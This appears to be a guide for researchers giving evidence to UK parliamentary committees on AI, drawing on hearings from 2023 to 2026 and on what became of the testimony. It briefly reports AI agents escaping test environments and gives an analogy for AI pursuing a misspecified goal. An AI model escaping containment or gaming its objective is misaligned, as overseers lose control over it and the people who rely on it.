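> I'd stop the police using live facial recognition for now, because mistakes send officers after innocent people and may fall more heavily on some groups. I'd think again once independent tests showed that the problem was fixed and Parliament had decided when the police could use it.

Hall spoke more carefully about the same technology in the Lords that October, keeping to claims she could defend without knowing whether a ban was right. She called facial recognition "a very mature technology that we have still not regulated", and said regulating it mattered more to her than managing the risks of generative AI.

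### Do vivid analogies help?

At Q10, Osborne told the best story of the January hearing. In Paris in 1908, a dog rescued a child from the Seine and was rewarded with a steak. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and people discovered that it was pushing them in. Osborne then explained that an AI system pursues the goal people give it, even when that isn't the goal they meant. This mechanism would be hard to explain as quickly without an analogy.

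Other analogies caused confusion. At Q44 Cohen imagined a button on Mars that was marked "geopolitical dominance" but would kill everyone. He argued that no country would race to press it if they all understood what it did. Eight questions later Fletcher spoke of the AI pressing the button. She had remembered the button but not that Cohen's argument was about international agreement.

In the Lords in September 2023, Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked Lawrence what was hype and what was real about AI over the next three years. Lawrence, who had brought a 3D-printed copy of a clay tablet, talked about the invention of writing and compared software engineers to scribes, who had power because few others could write. Lord Hall found this "very vivid" but had to check who the scribes were, and Lawrence still hadn't said whether AI was overhyped. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the government's AI taskforce,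 said it was "underhyped" because computing power was growing so fast.

By April 2026 MPs had less patience for analogies. When the chair described AI as a race, Lawrence objected to the comparison, referring to Usain Bolt and *Life of Brian*. Justin Madders then said he wanted to avoid "crude analogies" and get some facts about the UK's strengths. Lawrence apologised, then used a football analogy.

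An analogy seems worth using when it explains how something works and the witness immediately says what each part stands for. It is a poor substitute for evidence that something has happened, which is why Cohen's horse analogy failed. One analogy is probably enough for a panel.

### One witness before both Houses

Wendy Hall appeared before the Commons science committee in February 2023, a Lords committee that October and the Commons business committee in April 2026. Three hearings are too few to establish how the Houses differ, particularly as the subjects and chairs also changed, but they show what a witness might notice.

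Commons and Lords transcripts differ most visibly in how they number questions. In the Commons transcripts, almost every question from a member gets its own number. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from October, one number can cover a whole topic, including follow-ups from several peers. Hall's Lords panel ran only from Q29 to Q36 but contained far more than eight questions. A researcher trying to find or cite an exact remark in a Lords transcript may have to read several pages under one number.

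Baroness Stowell, the Lords chair, also summed up as she went along, which gave witnesses a chance to correct her. At Q31 she suggested that all three witnesses thought the government's plans for regulation, which predated the boom in language models, were perhaps no longer enough. "I would not agree," said Hall. When Stowell asked what she did think, Hall said the principles still held even though the plans had not taken account of ChatGPT. At Q32 Baroness Harding asked about the light-touch approach, and Hall said the need for regulation had grown. Her answers gave the committee a much more precise account of her view than Stowell's summary had. If Hall had let the summary pass, the committee could reasonably have treated it as her evidence.

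The Lords did not always question witnesses more closely, though. Lord Lipsey pointed out that even an unlikely disaster matters if it is bad enough, and asked whether the government had avoided addressing the remote possibility that AI would kill everyone. Hall said AI wouldn't do so, at least "in our lifetimes", but soon afterwards she called existential risks possible. Nobody asked how she knew, or how she reconciled the two statements.

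In the Commons, Stringer had asked Hall the hardest question of the three hearings. At Q147 he said that computers were everywhere but had had little visible effect on economic growth, and asked why AI would add the more than half a trillion pounds she had been predicting. Hall said it was "quite a hard question" and talked about jobs, skills and the difficulty of growing start-ups into large companies. She finished by saying she didn't know whether that helped. What she said was useful, but it didn't answer his question. She could have said where the forecast came from and what would have to go right for it to come true, or offered to send the working.

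Hall was consistent on one point. She told the Lords in 2023 that the government needed an independent advisory body like the old AI Council, and she told the Commons in 2026 that ministers still had no such advice. A witness can reasonably repeat a recommendation that nobody has acted on.

### When another panel comes first

In February 2023 Hall gave evidence straight after Google, BT and Microsoft. Bell, who was chairing, asked her whether the big technology companies took AI's risks seriously enough. She talked about Britain's need for its own language model and about China's progress, but never said whether the companies did. An academic who gives evidence after companies has a rare chance to correct them without their being able to reply, and can use it by noting one or two of their claims during the earlier panel and responding to those.

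In October 2026, four AI companies gave evidence immediately after their critics. MPs put the critics' evidence to the companies and also asked about their work with the AI Security Institute. The institute's director was on the next panel, so MPs could then ask the director about the same work.

This makes specific claims more valuable for witnesses who go first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high", Koopman reported. A company can simply disagree with that. Kokotajlo also alleged that someone had blocked publication of some of OpenAI's internal research and forecasts. MPs can ask the company which ones were blocked and who decided. Steven Adler, another former employee, acknowledged that OpenAI's culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. OpenAI's representative could have made that point an hour later,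 so making it first was sensible as well as honest.

Company witnesses had a harder job. They had seen the committee's possible questions in advance, but could not know exactly what their former colleagues would say. The next day, in a statement from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules. This was his view as chair, and the companies might well dispute it.

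A researcher representing a company should separate what they know from what they have only heard inside the firm. If they don't know whether a former colleague's allegation is true, they can say so and promise a written answer. That may look evasive at the hearing, but a confident denial that turns out to be false would do far more damage.

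## What happens to testimony after the hearing

After a hearing, staff publish a transcript, members agree a report in private and ministers are supposed to respond to it. The witness still needs to check the transcript and send anything they promised.

### Checking the transcript

Transcripts come out quickly. UK Parliament published the transcript of a Commons AI hearing two days after it took place on 10 May 2023, and published the transcript of the human rights committee's February 2026 session with Narayan after six days. Press coverage is even faster. Koopman's story about the October 2026 hearing went online at 3:49pm, eleven minutes before the company witnesses were due to finish.

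The Joint Committee on Human Rights asks witnesses to send corrections to the clerk within 14 days of receiving the transcript. Others may have quoted the transcript by then. In the Lords, staff put corrections into a new version headed "Corrected oral evidence". In the Commons, a correction goes into a separate note and the original wording stays in the transcript, so a witness there has more reason to send corrections quickly.

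Cohen's answer to the Science and Technology Committee at Q29 in January 2023 shows why checking the transcript matters. He was explaining which kinds of AI would be safe, and the transcript has him talking about "training a human to imitate AI". He almost certainly meant training an AI to imitate a human, because the same sentence later refers to "the human it is imitating", and at Q15 he had described the economic value of high-quality imitations of people. The sentence before the quoted one has the same reversal.

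Cohen may have misspoken, or the transcriber may have misheard him, and the recording would probably settle it. Either way, the mistake is in the part of his evidence that a legislator would most need. A correction would have taken two lines:

> In Michael Cohen's second answer under Q29, "human imitation of AI" should read "AI imitation of humans", and "training a human to imitate AI" should read "training an AI to imitate a human".

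Smaller slips are common. In the Business and Trade Committee's April 2026 transcript, Lawrence complains about "supply-side simulation", which must be "stimulation". Witnesses can easily miss errors like these because they know what they meant, so it helps to have a colleague read the transcript too.

Witnesses can't use a correction to improve an argument. Osborne, for example, could not have used one to change his call to outlaw police facial recognition into a call for a pause. He could instead have written to the committee to explain what he thought on reflection.

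### Sending what was promised

A witness who offers to send a figure or a paper should agree a date with the clerk, ideally before leaving the building. Members agreed the November 2026 report four weeks after the October hearing, and staff needed a draft well before that. A week is a sensible limit unless the clerk says otherwise.

The letter should give the question number, answer the question in its first sentence and attach the source. As with other written evidence, the witness should wait for the committee to publish the letter before publishing it elsewhere.

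Committees sometimes keep seeking evidence after the planned final hearing. In the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, Byrne called the ministers who appeared on 8 July 2026 the "final panel" of the inquiry into AI and the workforce. Two months later, in a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026), he pressed Henry de Zoete, the director of the AI Security Institute, for an urgent meeting, which he said the committee needed to conclude the inquiry. A researcher with relevant results can therefore still ask the clerk whether those results would be useful, even if the hearings seem to be over.

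### Drafting, agreement and publication

Staff usually write the first draft of the report under the chair's direction. Members then discuss it in private and can propose amendments and vote on them. The formal minutes record any votes, so they can show whether a committee was split. Committees generally try to agree unanimously, because ministers find it easier to dismiss a report that split the committee along party lines. This probably favours testimony that members of several parties can accept.

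Witnesses don't approve the draft or see how it uses their words. After members agree the text, production takes a short time. It took eight days for the November report on AI safety and five for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report in September.

During that gap a committee may send out embargoed copies, mostly to journalists and sometimes to witnesses. Recipients can read them and prepare comments, but can't publish anything before the stated time. Leaking a draft is more serious, and the House can treat it as a contempt.

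On publication day, a witness should search the report for question numbers as well as their own name, because committees often use an answer in the text and identify its source only in a footnote.

### Governance of AI: from twelve challenges to a final report

By 8 November 2023 the Commons inquiry into the governance of AI had reached question 755, and the committee running it had become the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Osborne and Cohen's panel was asked about seven per cent of those questions, which is a fair reason not to expect one hour of testimony to determine a report.

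The interim report, published on 31 August 2023, set out twelve challenges for policymakers: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, "black box" systems that nobody can explain, open-source models, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination and existential risk. At least half of these had come up in Osborne and Cohen's evidence. That doesn't show that their evidence got the subjects into the report, since most were obvious topics for such an inquiry.

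Existential risk is the best example to follow, because both witnesses had told MPs to take it seriously. At Q45 Osborne called the bleak scenario "realistic" and compared humanity's position to that of the dodo. Members listed the risk as the last of the twelve challenges in their interim report. They attributed the fear to "some people" and said that if the threat was possible, governance had to protect national security.

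By its final report, on 28 May 2024, the committee had become a little more definite. It judged that existential risk might not be an immediate concern and that policy should concentrate on the present, but that nobody should ignore the risk. After sixteen months of evidence, the subject was still in the report, but the committee treated it as much less urgent than the first two witnesses had wanted. Cohen's remedy, a law against certain designs of long-term planning agents, is not among the twelve challenges.

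At Q32, Cohen argued that regulators should look at how developers design black-box algorithms, because inspecting the finished model was less likely to work. When the committee's final report came out, Clark said in comments carried by Wired-Gov that there would have to be "a bigger emphasis on testing the outputs". That is closer to Metcalfe's suggestion of checking for repeatable results than to Cohen's approach, but Clark was talking about bias, while Cohen's doubts about testing concerned catastrophes.

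The committee's sharpest recommendation in 2024, which was unrelated to the first hearing, concerned testing AI models before release. Developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) do this testing. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee found that the institute had been unable to get access to some models, and the committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

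Ministers did not do what the committee asked after either report. In the interim report, members urged them to include a narrowly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws, but the speech that November had no such bill. The final report appeared two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election, so a different government had to reply. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of legal powers to access models as a gap.

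### Language models: how the Lords handled disagreement

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had to choose between conflicting witnesses. Hogarth had told it that AI was underhyped, while Hall had said that AI would not wipe out the human race. In February 2024 the committee concluded that fears of extinction were exaggerated. It thought a smaller catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out.

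Members also criticised the government for taking too narrow a view of AI safety. They wanted it to pay more attention to the technology's opportunities and near-term risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). This was much nearer to Hall's view, but they did not fully adopt it, because they also supported mandatory safety tests.

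Hogarth had more success arguing that private companies had a conflict of interest because they were defining the frontier of the technology themselves. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* links this concern to a recommendation for stronger governance in the technology department and the regulators, to protect them from "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee.

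Members of the Communications and Digital Committee seem to have discounted both sides of the debate on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, as self-interested. Witnesses on 8 November 2023 included Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, according to the committee's transcript. Both organisations favour openness. Solaiman stressed disclosure and transparency in assessing risks.

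In the House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), members described a race between open and closed developers, each seeking rules that would suit its own business. They favoured neither side and asked ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. An academic with nothing to sell has an advantage in such a dispute, as long as they have declared any company funding.

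Ministers mostly kept to their existing policy. Within days of the report, they confirmed the approach they had set out in March 2023, to give existing regulators a set of principles and hold off on a new law. Committee members were unhappy with the formal reply, and in May Baroness Stowell, the chair, complained to ministers that they were not doing enough about copyright.

### AI safety and security: following the footnotes

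Three footnotes in the first few paragraphs of the November 2026 report cite oral evidence. They show how easy it is to misread a question number.

| Footnote | Reference given | Claim it supports | Likely hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q195–199 | AI could bring the UK significant benefits | 8 July or 13 October 2026 |
| 4 | 14 April 2026, Q6–7 | The UK could lead the world in exporting AI assurance | 14 April 2026 |
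| 5 | Q6–7, Q13, Q16, Q23 | Frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks | 13 October 2026 |

Footnote 4 is the only one of the three that names a hearing. In April, Justin Madders asked Hall whether she had anything to add to Lawrence's answer about the UK's strengths. She said that AI assurance (testing and evaluating products before release) was "going to get very big" and that Britain could lead in it. The committee used this fairly, but the sentence in the report also includes exports and gaining influence over how AI develops, neither of which Hall mentioned in those two answers.

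Footnote 5 also cites Q6–7, but it can't refer to the April hearing, because it includes Q23 and that hearing ended at Q22. Committees normally leave out the title when they cite evidence from the inquiry they are reporting on, which suggests the footnote refers to the October hearing. If so, the references probably all come from the first panel, and the committee's central warning rests on evidence from the companies' critics.

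The first footnote is harder to place. In July, Byrne asked Narayan from Q195 to Q199 how AI would make Britain richer and more independent, then changed the subject at Q200. That fits the claim very well. But the footnote has no title, so by the usual convention it should refer to the October hearing, where three panels in three hours could just about have got through 199 questions. Anyone relying on the reference should check both transcripts. Researchers citing testimony should always give the date as well as the question number.

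The committee also left some of Hall's April evidence out of its opening argument. At Q8 she said "we still have time", because AI was not moving as quickly as the companies claimed. Earlier she had accused Anthropic of crying wolf about the dangers of its Mythos model. Members cite Hall on the economic opportunity, then describe a technology advancing faster than people's ability to control it. They had a decent reason to give her view of the pace less weight by November, since AI agents had escaped from test environments after she spoke. But they don't tell readers that Hall had disagreed about the pace.

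### How much influence do committees have?

The best-known study of how government responds to committee recommendations is by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell (*Parliamentary Affairs*, 2013). They examined seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. They sorted the committees' recommendations by how much change each would require, compared them with the government's replies and later actions, and interviewed people in Parliament and government.

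Ministers accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations, and a similar share was implemented. Recommendations for minor changes succeeded more often, but around a third of those for significant changes succeeded too.

Those numbers are higher than a cynic would expect, but ministers can accept a recommendation they already planned to carry out, and a committee can raise its score by asking for less. The data also stop in 2010, when MPs began electing committee chairs. Most importantly for a witness, the study counts recommendations, so it can't show how often a witness's testimony led to one.

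Benton and Russell thought the count missed much of what committees do. Their interviewees described other kinds of influence, such as contributing to debate, drawing attention to neglected subjects, exposing failures and making officials more careful because they might have to explain themselves in public.

For *Dramas at Westminster* (2020), Marc Geddes observed committees from the inside and interviewed the people who worked on them. He found that MPs approached the job in different ways. Some became specialists, some were "lone wolves" pursuing their own causes, some came to learn, and some hardly turned up. Testimony seems most likely to change the minds of those who came to learn, and they may not be the ones asking the most confident questions.

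### Do committees decide first and quote later?

A sceptic would say that committees have already made up their minds and call witnesses for show. The AI safety inquiry offers some support for this view. Three weeks before the October hearing, Byrne's committee was asking whether the law should require safety tests before release. The day after the hearing, Byrne said in a statement from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the inquiry would "propose the new rules Britain needs". Members still had four weeks to consider whether new rules were needed, and they went on to find ten gaps. The selective use of Hall also supports the sceptic's view.

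It isn't conclusive, however. A committee that publishes its questions in advance is bound to produce a report that resembles them, whatever it hears. Members had also taken months of evidence on AI in the earlier inquiry, so they had grounds for some of their opinions before October. And the governance inquiry doesn't fit the theory neatly, because the committee kept existential risk on its list through to the final report even though Metcalfe thought Cohen's scenario unrealistic.

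The objection is probably right about emphasis and often about the general direction of a report. Witnesses have a better chance of affecting the details, such as which gap goes on the list or which weakness in a voluntary scheme the report discusses. This is another reason to arrive with a specific proposal.

Even when testimony doesn't change a report, members can use it later to question ministers. On 30 November 2026, twelve days after the AI safety report came out, Byrne questioned the prime minister at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees take evidence from prime ministers. He published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

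Burnham announced four principles. The first three were that people must keep control of AI at every level, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, and that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. The fourth was to get the most benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from bad actors. Byrne told him that these principles echoed the committee's report. Some clearly do, because the ten gaps it identified include incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims.

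But Burnham gave other reasons for acting. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent the day before, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also mentioned conversations with other leaders and with the laboratories, including Anthropic, where he said some people had told the government that intervention was needed. He did not credit the committee in the published exchange. Several of these sources were making similar arguments in the same few weeks, so nobody can say how much the October witnesses contributed.

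The principles also stop short of the legal powers that committee members had asked for, and Burnham called them the start of a conversation. Byrne pressed him on whether the companies would go along with them, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the laboratories directly and that even they were becoming worried.

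Ministers should reply formally to the November report by 18 January 2027. The committee has promised to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions, so a witness who spots a weak or evasive passage in the reply should send the clerk a short note about it.
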